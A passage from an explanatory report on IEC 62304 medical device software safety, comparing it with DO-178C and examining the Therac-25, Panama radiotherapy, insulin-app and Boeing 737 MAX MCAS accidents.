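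The Johner Institute doubts that a detailed design for a unit makes sense. It argues that a design divides something into components, and a unit is by definition a component that the manufacturer has chosen not to divide. This objection depends partly on what "design" means. The amendment requires enough detail "to allow correct implementation", and a description of the calculation that converts a dose into a motor speed could provide that without dividing the unit.

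### Ready-made, segregated and older software

The pump probably runs on an operating system that its manufacturer bought. IEC 62304 calls this SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". The term covers generally available software not developed for the medical device, and older software without adequate development records. In every class, the manufacturer must record the name, supplier and version of each SOUP item. In Classes B and C, it must also specify what it needs the item to do and what hardware and software the item needs to run. If the item's failure could contribute to a hazardous situation, the manufacturer must check the supplier's published list of known faults for anything dangerous.

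The manufacturer does not have to obtain the supplier's design or test records for software of unknown provenance (SOUP), even in Class C. This is practical, since few suppliers would provide them, but a list of known faults includes only those that somebody has found and published. Under the amendment, a manufacturer cannot claim that a complete medical device software system is SOUP.

Segregation allows different parts of one program to have different classes. Each part inherits the class of the whole unless the manufacturer documents why a lower class is justified and how it has kept the part separate. The pump's display software might be in Class A while its rate control is in Class C. The amendment's example of segregation is running parts on different processors that share no resources, but it allows other methods if the architecture ensures they are effective. DO-178C's rules on partitioning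 serve the same purpose.

Legacy software is medical device software that is legally on the market but lacks enough evidence that its development followed the current standard. Since 2015, the standard has given manufacturers an alternative route to compliance for legacy software. They review reports of incidents and near-incidents, assess the risks of continued use, and compare their existing records with those the standard requires. For each missing record, they decide whether to produce it based on how much they estimate that would reduce risk. They must have at least a record of system tests, and they must document why continued use is justified.

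This comparison covers requirements, architecture, system testing and risk management, but not detailed design, unit verification or integration testing, even for Class C software. Writing a design ten years after the code might add little to safety, and experience in use provides some evidence that a new program would lack. But Kaestner says that companies have "to some extent" used the clause to cheat, which is why the drafters of the second edition propose to move it into an annex of guidance.

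### How the standard differs from DO-178C

| Question | DO-178C | IEC 62304 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the grade? | The worst failure condition, from the system safety assessment | The worst injury for which the risk is unacceptable after outside protections |
| Must someone else check the work? | For 18 objectives at Level B and 30 at Level A | No requirement |
| How much of the code must tests exercise? | All statements at Level C, all decision outcomes at Level B, MC/DC at Level A | No structural coverage requirement |
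| Must the developer qualify its tools? | Yes, if a tool replaces or reduces checks | No, but the developer has to plan for and control its tools in the stricter classes |
| Can it use ready-made software? | Hard to approve above Level D | Yes, in any class, under the SOUP rules |
| Who reviews compliance? | The certification authority, which receives some records and can demand the rest | An internal or external auditor, with any further review left to regulators |

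The first three differences matter most for software in the strictest safety class. Under IEC 62304, one engineer could write a Class C unit, choose its acceptance criteria and verify it. The team could pass every system test without learning that the tests never ran the code that handles a blocked tube. Many manufacturers measure structural coverage anyway, but they could stop and still comply.

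Under the 2019 draft, an assessor determines conformity by inspecting the required documents and assessing the processes, activities and tasks. This can be an internal audit rather than an outside review. Inspection works only if the documents reflect how the team developed the software. The Johner Institute reports that even some large corporations write two versions of their software requirements, one for auditors and one for developers. It blames the standard's clause on requirements, which mixes the needs of users and regulators with product requirements and design decisions. This is one consultancy's observation, with no figure for how common the practice is. Where it happens, an auditor could approve documents that the developers never used.

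IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release of the device, even for a phone app with no hardware of its own. For the pump, validation would include checking whether nurses can reliably enter 2.5 millilitres per hour rather than 25. The rate-control software could meet every requirement and still deliver the wrong dose because a nurse entered the wrong rate. IEC refers manufacturers to other standards for this work, including IEC 60601-1 for medical electrical equipment and IEC 82304-1 for software sold as a product in its own right.

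### How regulators use it

In the United States, compliance with IEC 62304 is voluntary. A 1997 law allows the FDA to recognise consensus standards, which manufacturers can then use to satisfy parts of an application to sell a device (FDA, 2013). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum listed the 2006 edition among the standards that the FDA recognised (IMDRF, 2015), and the agency now recognises the version that includes the 2015 amendment. A manufacturer may submit a declaration that it conforms to the standard, which can replace some of the documents it would otherwise send.

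FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends what documentation to send. The agency aligned the guidance's terms with IEC 62304 where possible and encourages developers to consider the standard, but the guidance has its own two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced. Enhanced applies if a software failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury, and manufacturers have to judge this before counting any risk control measures.

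The morphine pump with a hardware limiter can therefore be in Class A under IEC 62304 and still need Enhanced documentation for the FDA. That documentation includes a software design specification and unit and integration test results, which Class A does not require. The FDA's approach gives the manufacturer less reason to overstate what its limiter can do. The agency also asks for a safety case for infusion pumps.

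In the European Union, if a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, its device is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. European standards bodies adopted the 2015 amendment to IEC 62304 under a European Commission mandate, to support the medical device directives then in force. Two regulations have since replaced those directives, and the Johner Institute reports that IEC 62304 is not yet harmonised under them, so following it does not bring that presumption. Manufacturers still have strong practical reasons to comply. The institute regards the standard as the state of the art, and IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), a guide from a software consultancy, reports that auditors routinely check for the documents the standard requires.

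### The second edition

The IEC has been trying for years to replace the first edition. It put a draft to a vote in February 2018 and issued another in 2019. The 2019 draft passed in the IEC but failed in ISO and in CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, according to a committee note in iTeh's *Health software*. A third draft followed in January 2021, and the project was marked as withdrawn about a year later. Kaestner attributes the failure to a lack of consensus among the main stakeholders.

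The current attempt began with a short design specification that came out of the failed one. The 2025 committee draft drew just under 1,500 comments, and the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the working group would issue a second committee draft before going further. The institute estimates publication in 2029, assuming that the final draft will not appear before 2028, while the IEC forecasts publication in October 2028.

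Several companies give a much earlier publication date for the second edition. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* announces publication on 12 August 2026, and MedDeviceGuide also gives August 2026. But the project entry for IEC's *Health software*, which Serbia's standards body reproduces, lists the project as still at the committee-draft stage, which comes before the drafts on which countries vote. The next draft was due on 29 May 2026. IntuitionLabs still described the second edition as a draft in late October 2026. Manufacturers should keep using the edition in force.

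The new edition, whose wording may change, would cover all health software, including hospital record systems that are not medical devices, and would replace the safety classes with two "process rigour levels". Level I roughly corresponds to Class A, and Level II to Classes B and C. According to Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304*, software would qualify for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. Protections outside the software would still count, so the pump's limiter could still lower the software's level.

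The draft would also change the rule about probability. Manufacturers would assume with probability 1 that the software contains defects, but could argue that a defect is not certain to cause a failure. This describes software more accurately, but it also encourages manufacturers to estimate a likelihood that they usually can't measure. To limit this, the draft requires them to justify a lower likelihood, and to assume the highest one if they can't quantify it. How well this works will depend on what justifications auditors accept.

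Kaestner and Furlong expect both levels to require more than the present classes. Even Level I would require some architectural work, and manufacturers at both levels would have to document their verification methods and how independent the checkers were. Level II would add static code review, which examines the code without running it. These changes would narrow the gap with DO-178C, although requiring manufacturers to document how independent a checker was is weaker than requiring them to use an independent checker.

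If Level II, which combines Classes B and C, requires everything that Class C does now, software that can cause only minor injuries will need much more work. If it requires less, the most dangerous software will get less scrutiny. The Johner Institute reports a discussion about letting manufacturers use their development plans to restore something like the old Classes B and C within Level II, which would solve this problem but undo much of the simplification.

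Most of the institute's detailed criticisms refer to the earlier, failed draft, and it has not yet checked them all against the new one. It objected that the draft kept the muddled clause on requirements and an outdated list of acceptance criteria for units. The draft allowed agile development, in which teams work in short cycles, but its process diagram suggested a fixed sequence. It also separated security risk management from other risk management, which might lead manufacturers to think they need two systems. The institute concluded that calling the draft a second edition was "perhaps a bit of an exaggeration", since the 2015 amendment had changed almost more.

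## Accident reports from medical devices

Investigators of a software accident can sometimes trace the harm to a single variable or keystroke, so their reports can show in detail how a dangerous fault got past the developers. But the reports don't give a failure rate, because nobody reports the treatments that went well. A fault that looks obvious in hindsight may also have been one of thousands of possible faults a reviewer could have worried about.

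This hindsight affects any judgement about whether IEC 62304 would have prevented an accident. Two of the best-documented medical cases, the Therac-25 and the Panama overexposures, happened before the IEC published the standard in 2006, so any answer about them is counterfactual. Someone who already knows the fault can always find a clause that might have exposed it. A fairer test is what a competent but ordinary team, unaware of the fault, would probably have done under that clause.

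### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. They had no detailed information about how AECL developed and managed the software. Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, writes that nobody officially investigated the accidents.

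In the machine's electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In its X-ray mode, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a target to produce X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their strength. The magnets, target and filter sat on a turntable, so a full-strength beam could kill the patient if the turntable was in the wrong position.

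An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam, and mechanical interlocks to prevent unsafe treatments. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when the patient needed "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed return through the other fields and started the beam. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units she had requested. Such stops were common, so she pressed "P" to proceed. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock, was getting up from the table when the beam came on again. The operator couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested that he received 16,500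 to 25,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) instead of the prescribed 180. He died five months later.

Several tasks ran at the same time on the machine's computer and shared variables in its memory. The overdose happened in these steps:

1. The operator entered X-ray mode and moved to the bottom of the screen, which the program treated as the end of data entry.
2. The data-entry routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set several bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
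3. The program looked for edits during this time only while a certain flag was set, but a delay routine cleared the flag the first time it ran.
4. The operator changed the mode to electrons and returned to the bottom of the screen within the eight seconds. The data-entry routine missed the change and kept the X-ray settings.
5. A separate task read the corrected mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.

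This fault is a race condition, meaning that its effect depends on the order in which events occur. Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that the beam settings matched the turntable position. The display showed an underdose because the beam had overwhelmed the instruments measuring it.

Three weeks later, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, practised the correction with her until he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

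A different fault caused an overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. To line up the patient, operators could turn the turntable to a third position, where a mirror and a light showed where the beam would fall. While the machine waited, a set-up routine ran several hundred times and added 1 to a variable on each pass. Another routine checked the turntable position only if this variable was not zero. The variable was a single byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255, so adding 1 to 255 reset it to 0 and the check was skipped.

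On every 256th pass, the program therefore skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command on one of those passes, and the beam came on at full energy with the mirror in its path. The patient received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the planned 86. An operator who gives the command at a random moment has about a 1 in 256 chance of doing so when the check is skipped, so extensive testing can miss the fault and leave it to injure someone later. AECL corrected it by storing a fixed number in the variable instead of adding 1.

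The cause of the other three overdoses remains uncertain, although Leveson and Turner think software probably caused at least one of them.

### Reused code and a probability of 10⁻¹¹

One programmer wrote the Therac-25 software over several years, starting from the code for an earlier machine, the Therac-6. AECL also reused Therac-20 routines for electron mode. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found the same data-entry fault in his Therac-20. Whenever a new class of students started using the machine, their unusual ways of editing the data blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so nobody was hurt and nobody suspected the software. The Therac-20's years of safe use were evidence that its hardware protection worked, but very little evidence that its code was safe.

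AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. The analysis gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹, with no justification for either. It excluded remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, so the figures apparently covered only hardware failures and random disturbances in the computer.

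AECL made another numerical claim after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. Its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but they suspected a faulty switch on the turntable and modified the design. AECL then told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", while admitting to the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the hospital staff did not believe the machine could be responsible. Their physicist later cited AECL's figure as the reason.

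AECL handled complaints badly from the start. After the first overdose, in Marietta, Georgia, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers said it could not. In February 1986, AECL sent the Yakima hospital two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. AECL already knew about the Hamilton accident, and the Marietta patient had sued the company three months earlier. The Tyler physicist said AECL staff told him in March that they knew of no overexposures.

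After the second Tyler accident, AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape the switch open. The FDA objected that the letter did not explain the defect or the danger. When the agency asked for a software test plan, AECL answered that no single plan existed. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic had recommended an independent sensor for the turntable position in September 1985, but AECL did not agree to add one until February 1987, after the last overdose. It eventually installed hardware protection against both kinds of accident.

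### What IEC 62304 might have changed at AECL

The Therac-25's software would have been in Class C because so much of the hardware protection was gone. The right-hand column of this table is a counterfactual judgement.

| Clause of IEC 62304 | What AECL would have had to do | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3, safety class | Assume that the software will fail | Helps, because AECL could no longer dismiss programming errors |
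| 5.2, requirements | Write down what the software must do | Helps if somebody requires a check that beam and turntable match |
| 5.5, unit verification | Check units against criteria such as boundary conditions and event sequence | Good chance of finding the counter fault, less chance of finding the race condition |
| 5.7, system testing | Test the whole program against its requirements | Produces test records and probably misses both faults, which depend on precise timing |
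| 7.1, causes of hazardous situations | Look for dangerous software failures, and check known faults in reused code of unknown provenance | May lead to better protection, but the fault list misses the race condition, which nobody had yet recognised |
| 6 and 9, maintenance and problem resolution | Evaluate complaints and look for trends | Might have connected the first three injuries before the Tyler deaths |

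Unit verification is the most promising of these. A reviewer who checks boundary conditions should ask what happens when a one-byte counter passes 255. The race condition is harder to find this way, because it arose between concurrent tasks, and a reviewer could read each task separately without noticing it. IEC 62304 also doesn't require an independent checker, so whoever overlooked the overflow could also have been responsible for checking the code.

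Better complaint handling might have saved more lives than better code review, but AECL did investigate the Hamilton accident and misidentified its cause. Under the standard, it could have filed a problem report that listed the switch as the cause and a record showing that the new switch design worked.

IEC 62304 would not have required AECL to keep the hardware interlocks. It allows Class C software to be the only protection against a fatal overdose if the manufacturer judges the overall risk acceptable under ISO 14971. The extra work required for Class C gives manufacturers a reason to keep hardware protection, but a company that trusts its software as much as AECL did might do the extra work instead.

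Other causes were further outside the standard's scope. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. The Tyler hospital treated a patient without a working intercom or video monitor. Operators had learned to ignore the machine's messages, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Designing messages that people take seriously is mainly part of usability engineering, which has its own standard.

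### Leveson's view thirty years later

The Therac-25 is a favourable case for a standard that concentrates on verification, because the machine's known faults were mistakes in the code. Leveson and Turner considered this unusual in 1993. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) wrote that almost all software-related accidents have involved flawed requirements, and complained that nearly all standards for safety-critical software still concentrate on whether the implementation is correct.

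Leveson bases this observation on 30 years of taking part in accident investigations and reading reports, but she gives no count. If verification removes most coding errors, the remaining accidents will come mainly from flawed requirements. Her observation would then partly show that the standards work, though it would still show where they leave the most danger.

Her criticism of risk figures is harder to answer. She wrote that in every accident she had studied, somebody had used a probabilistic risk assessment to persuade decision-makers that the accident could not happen. IEC 62304 assumes that software will fail, which prevents the crudest version of this mistake, but a manufacturer can still be far too optimistic about a protection outside the software.

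Leveson also warned that companies may do only the safety work a standard requires, because they feel that compliance fulfils their moral and legal duty. She rejected the belief that extensive past use makes reused software safer, since the same code can be harmless in one machine and lethal in another. IEC 62304's rules on software of unknown provenance partly reflect this, since manufacturers of Class B or C software must specify what the new device needs from a reused component, however long it has been in use.

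### The Panama overexposures

Physicists at the Instituto Oncológico Nacional (ION), a cancer hospital in Panama, used a planning program from the company Multidata to calculate how long each radiation treatment should last. The program did not control the beam. Most treatments of the pelvis used shielding blocks to protect healthy tissue. The physicist traced the outline of each block on a tablet, and the program accounted for the blocks in its calculation.

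The part of the program that mapped the dose accepted at most four blocks, and one of the doctors wanted five. According to the IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001), the physicists at first left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few per cent too low. In August 2000, they found that they could enter all the blocks as a single block by tracing a loop around the inner edges and then a second around the outer edges. The program accepted this, and its diagram showed the blocks in the right places.

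The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, sent a team of experts, who tried different ways of entering the blocks:

| How the blocks were traced | Calculated treatment time |
|---|---|
| Each block separately | Correct |
| All blocks as one, with the two loops in opposite directions | Essentially correct |
| All blocks as one, with both loops in the same direction | About twice as long as it should be |
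| One small corner block, with two loops in the same direction | Also about twice as long |

The last test showed that the error did not depend on the number of blocks. When both loops ran in the same direction, the program calculated about half the true dose at a depth of 10 centimetres. It then doubled the treatment time to make up for a shortfall that did not exist. Consultants from a US cancer hospital suspected that the program failed to account for scattered radiation when users entered blocks this way, but they could not fully explain the error.

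The physicists used the faulty method to plan treatments for 28 patients. By the time the IAEA team arrived in late May 2001, eight had died, and at least five of those deaths were probably caused by the radiation. The team expected about three quarters of the 20 survivors to develop serious complications.

Nobody noticed the error for seven months, even though treatment times were roughly double those of similar patients. Two physicists checked every chart, but only to confirm that someone had copied the computer's figures correctly. Nobody calculated a treatment time by hand. The staff treated 70 to 80 patients a day and worked across two hospitals, so the machine's operators had little chance to discuss an odd number with the people who had planned the treatment. In November 2000, doctors noticed that some patients had unusually long-lasting diarrhoea and asked the physicists to review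 their plans. The physicists found nothing wrong because they still assumed that the computer was right.

Auditors tested the program in February 2001, while the faulty method was in use. They planned a treatment with one block, measured the dose in a tank of water, and found it within 2.1% of the prescribed dose. They did not know that the physicists had changed their method, and there were no written procedures from which they could have learned this.

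### Where a compliant planning program could still fail

The audit is unusually good evidence that Multidata could have done system testing under IEC 62304, and kept full records of it, without finding the fault. That testing would have compared the program with its requirements, which presumably described up to four blocks entered one at a time. The auditors ran much the same kind of test, and the program passed.

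The clause on requirements was more likely to have helped. It covers inputs and warnings, so the developers could have required the program to reject any outline that looped around twice. That check would probably have prevented the overexposures, but somebody had to think of it first. The manual did not explain how to trace a block, and it stated in a separate section that the direction of the outline made no difference. This is true of a single loop, and the developers may never have considered a second one.

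Under clause 7, the manufacturer should also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A good analyst might have realised that a hospital that needed five blocks would be tempted to work around the limit of four, but an ordinary one might have written "user enters incorrect data" and listed the manual as the risk control measure. That entry would look complete to an auditor but would not have prevented the accident in Panama.

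The rules for setting the safety class could even have made things worse, since a healthcare procedure can count as a protection outside the software. Multidata's manual told users to verify results independently. A manufacturer could therefore justify a lower class, with less verification, by arguing that a physicist's hand calculation would catch a wrong treatment time. Nobody at ION did that calculation. An auditor might reject the argument, and the FDA would still ask for its Enhanced documentation.

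Most of the IAEA team's recommendations were outside the scope of the standard. The team wanted hospitals to test and approve any change in procedure, check computed treatment times by hand, and investigate unexpected symptoms promptly. It also recommended placing radiation detectors on patients, which would have revealed the excess dose whatever its cause. It recommended that manufacturers provide clearer instructions, on-screen warnings and software that is "as foolproof as possible".

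### A phone app that drained an insulin pump

Dangerous software faults still reach patients, although manufacturers have had IEC 62304 to follow since 2006. On 12 February 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care released version 2.7 of t:connect, an iPhone app that works with its t:slim X2 insulin pump. According to the FDA recall notice, a fault caused the app to crash, the phone's operating system restarted it automatically, and the cycle repeated from time to time. The resulting excessive Bluetooth communication could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. Without insulin, a person with diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

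By 15 April 2024, the FDA knew of 224 reported injuries and no deaths. The recall covered nearly 86,000 copies of the app, according to *More Than 200 Insulin Pump Users Injured After App Causes Malfunction*. That is about one reported injury per 380 copies, but it is not a failure rate, because the figures don't show how many pumps shut down without hurting anyone, how many injuries went unreported, or whether the app caused every reported injury.

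Tandem probably had most of the documents that IEC 62304 requires, since makers of such devices normally follow the standard. Any judgement about which clauses failed is also an inference from common practice.

When a manufacturer changes released software, it must consider whether the change could create a new cause of harm. The danger of a phone app crashing is only apparent to someone who traces the effects from the phone to the pump's battery. Otherwise, the crash looks like an inconvenience. Following the rules on ready-made software would probably not have revealed the danger either. The phone's operating system is software of unknown provenance, but its designers may have intended it to restart crashed apps, so this behaviour would not appear on a list of known faults.

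System testing could have exposed the problem if testers had left the new version connected to a real pump for days and watched the battery. IEC 62304 does not specify how long such a test should last. It would have been more reliable to limit how much power the pump uses to communicate with a phone, however badly the app behaves. That is a decision about the whole system's design, and a team working only on the app might never have raised it.

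A more recent recall involved a battery problem in the pump itself. AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026) describes two faults in a hospital infusion pump. One could make the pump display the wrong remaining battery capacity after a long period on battery power. Manufacturing Chemist's *Fresenius Kabi issues urgent software correction for Ivenix infusion pumps* reports a total of two serious injuries and no deaths by 18 November 2025. The battery display fault looks easier to catch than Tandem's. The pump's requirements presumably called for an accurate battery display, so a system test with a long enough run on battery power should have revealed the error.

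Tandem's maintenance and problem resolution worked much better than AECL's. According to MedTech Dive, Tandem corrected the fault in an app update in March 2024, about a month after releasing the faulty version. AECL took more than two years from the first overdose to its final plan of corrections. IEC 62304 may have contributed to the improvement, but so did modern reporting rules and the ease of updating a phone app. Easy updates had also allowed Tandem to distribute the fault to thousands of people within weeks.

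## Aircraft accidents in which software did what was specified

In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight control software did what its requirements specified, unlike in the Therac-25 overdoses, which came from mistakes in the code. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading and a flight control program responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

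DO-178C relies on system engineers to supply correct requirements. The 737 MAX crashes show in unusual detail how those engineers can get a requirement wrong, because investigators obtained so many internal documents. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, draws on about 600,000 pages of records.

### What MCAS was for

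Boeing created the MAX by putting larger engines on the existing 737. It mounted them further forward and higher to keep them clear of the ground, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In one tight turn that test pilots fly for certification, the control column became easier to pull when it should have kept resisting. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail.

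MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was above a threshold. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. But if the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one at a time and alternated between them from flight to flight. Birds and airport equipment sometimes damage these sensors. The House committee cites CNN's count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

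Boeing had already put a version of MCAS on a military tanker, the KC-46, with more protection:

| Feature | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One |
| Movements per activation | One | Repeated while the reading stayed high |
| Pulling back on the column | Stopped MCAS | Did not stop MCAS |

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the tanker was part of the reason Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new. AECL had made a similar mistake when it reused Therac-20 code without the Therac-20's protective circuits.

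### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the G-force were high, as in a tight turn. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Air pushes less strongly on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect.

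The redesign also let MCAS operate without a high G-force, so a single faulty sensor could now activate it in ordinary flight.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the higher limit also made each activation much longer:

0.6 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2 seconds

2.5 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 9 seconds

Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. MCAS would have stopped before then under the original limit, but the new limit allowed it to keep moving the stabiliser, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face more than twice as much movement as one who took four.

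The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test flights, which allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support these figures. The three-second figure dates back decades, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. Unlike airline pilots, test pilots also know which fault is coming.

Boeing had its own evidence that four seconds might be too short. In a 2012 simulator trial, one test pilot stopped a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds, but another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the House committee found no sign that anyone had told the FAA. The trial apparently let the stabiliser run until the pilot reacted, which is harsher than a single activation of MCAS, and one slow pilot can't show how common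 slow reactions are. But the trial did show that a trained pilot could take longer than Boeing assumed.

### A "major" failure

Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", the middle of the five severity categories. Certification rules allow a single failure to cause a major failure condition but not a catastrophic one, so this rating let Boeing rely on one sensor.

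The rating was based on Boeing's simulator sessions. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Boeing moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. On the real aircraft, a false high reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews therefore had to deal with several alarms at once, rather than the single fault presented in the simulator.

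Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise the movement easily, trim the aircraft back immediately, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. That procedure includes turning off two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. Boeing rated repeated activations as no worse than one because it assumed pilots would restore the trim after each.

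Three crews faced the failure in flight:

| Flight | Sensor error | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Trimmed against several activations, then used the cutout switches and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610 | About 20° | Trimmed against more than 20 activations, the last few only partly | 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59° | Trimmed back only partly, then used the cutout switches. Later they apparently turned the motor on again, and MCAS reactivated | 157 deaths |

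The crew of the first flight saved the aircraft, although even they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches to turn off the stabiliser motor, but did so too early. They could then move the stabiliser only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further it is out of trim. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two uncorrected activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

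For less usual flight conditions, Boeing rated a false activation as "hazardous", which required a probability of 10⁻⁷ or less. It counted the chance of being in those conditions, which it put at one in a thousand, towards the target. The system itself then had to achieve only 10⁻⁴:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing which conditions to flight-test. In the panel's view, the FAA never meant it to count towards a system's reliability.

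### The safety assessment that stopped at Revision C

The redesign should have sent Boeing back to its safety assessment. The Joint Authorities Technical Review traced what happened through successive revisions of the requirements:

| Revision | What MCAS could do | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|
| C | Operate at high speed | Boeing analysed this version |
| D | Operate at low speed too | The panel found no documented analysis |
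| E, the version the FAA certified | Operate at low speed too | The panel found no documented analysis |

Boeing considered high speed the critical case and saw no need to update the assessment. According to the NTSB, however, pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the redesign and kept the same rating. Both accounts can be true if nobody updated the formal assessment after the simulator session. The session may also have missed what the redesign had changed. AirlineRatings, an aviation news site, reports from the Indonesian investigation that, because of the "major" rating, Boeing did not use a simulator to test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated false activations.

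Boeing should have redone the hazard ratings to account for every alarm that a false reading sets off, and then redone the system safety assessment that depends on those ratings. It should also have redone its analysis of single and multiple failures, which had considered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing left this analysis alone because it already rated that case catastrophic, and adding MCAS could not raise the rating. But that case requires two failures, and MCAS had made a single failure dangerous, which is far more likely to occur.

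The rules for modified aircraft made the mistake easier because they focus on what the manufacturer has changed and what the change affects. Boeing had not changed the sensors, and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not cover the sensors' effect on MCAS. The panel recommended that the rules also cover unchanged systems that affect a changed one.

### What the FAA knew

Boeing says it told the FAA many times about the extension of MCAS to low speed, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe it. The FAA also received only a summary of the hazard ratings, while the assumptions behind them stayed in Boeing's internal documents. Some FAA employees therefore knew that MCAS had changed, but the agency's specialists would not have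 learned from the documents submitted for approval which sensors it used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

Part of this was deliberate. The House committee published the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, "there may be greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that MCAS was new. On the day Boeing approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot did.

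The FAA at first retained the authority to approve the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS. It later delegated both approvals to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. In January, it rejected Boeing's latest revision of the second analysis and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March 2017.

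Whether the MAX complied with the regulations is disputed. Indonesia's accident investigation committee, KNKT, concluded that the reliance on one sensor "met all certification requirements", given the mistaken assumptions about pilots. An unfinished FAA review after the first crash found no "noncompliances" either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, however, thought MCAS might count as part of a stall identification system, in which case its vulnerability to a single failure would not meet accepted FAA guidance.

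### Why the software could pass every check

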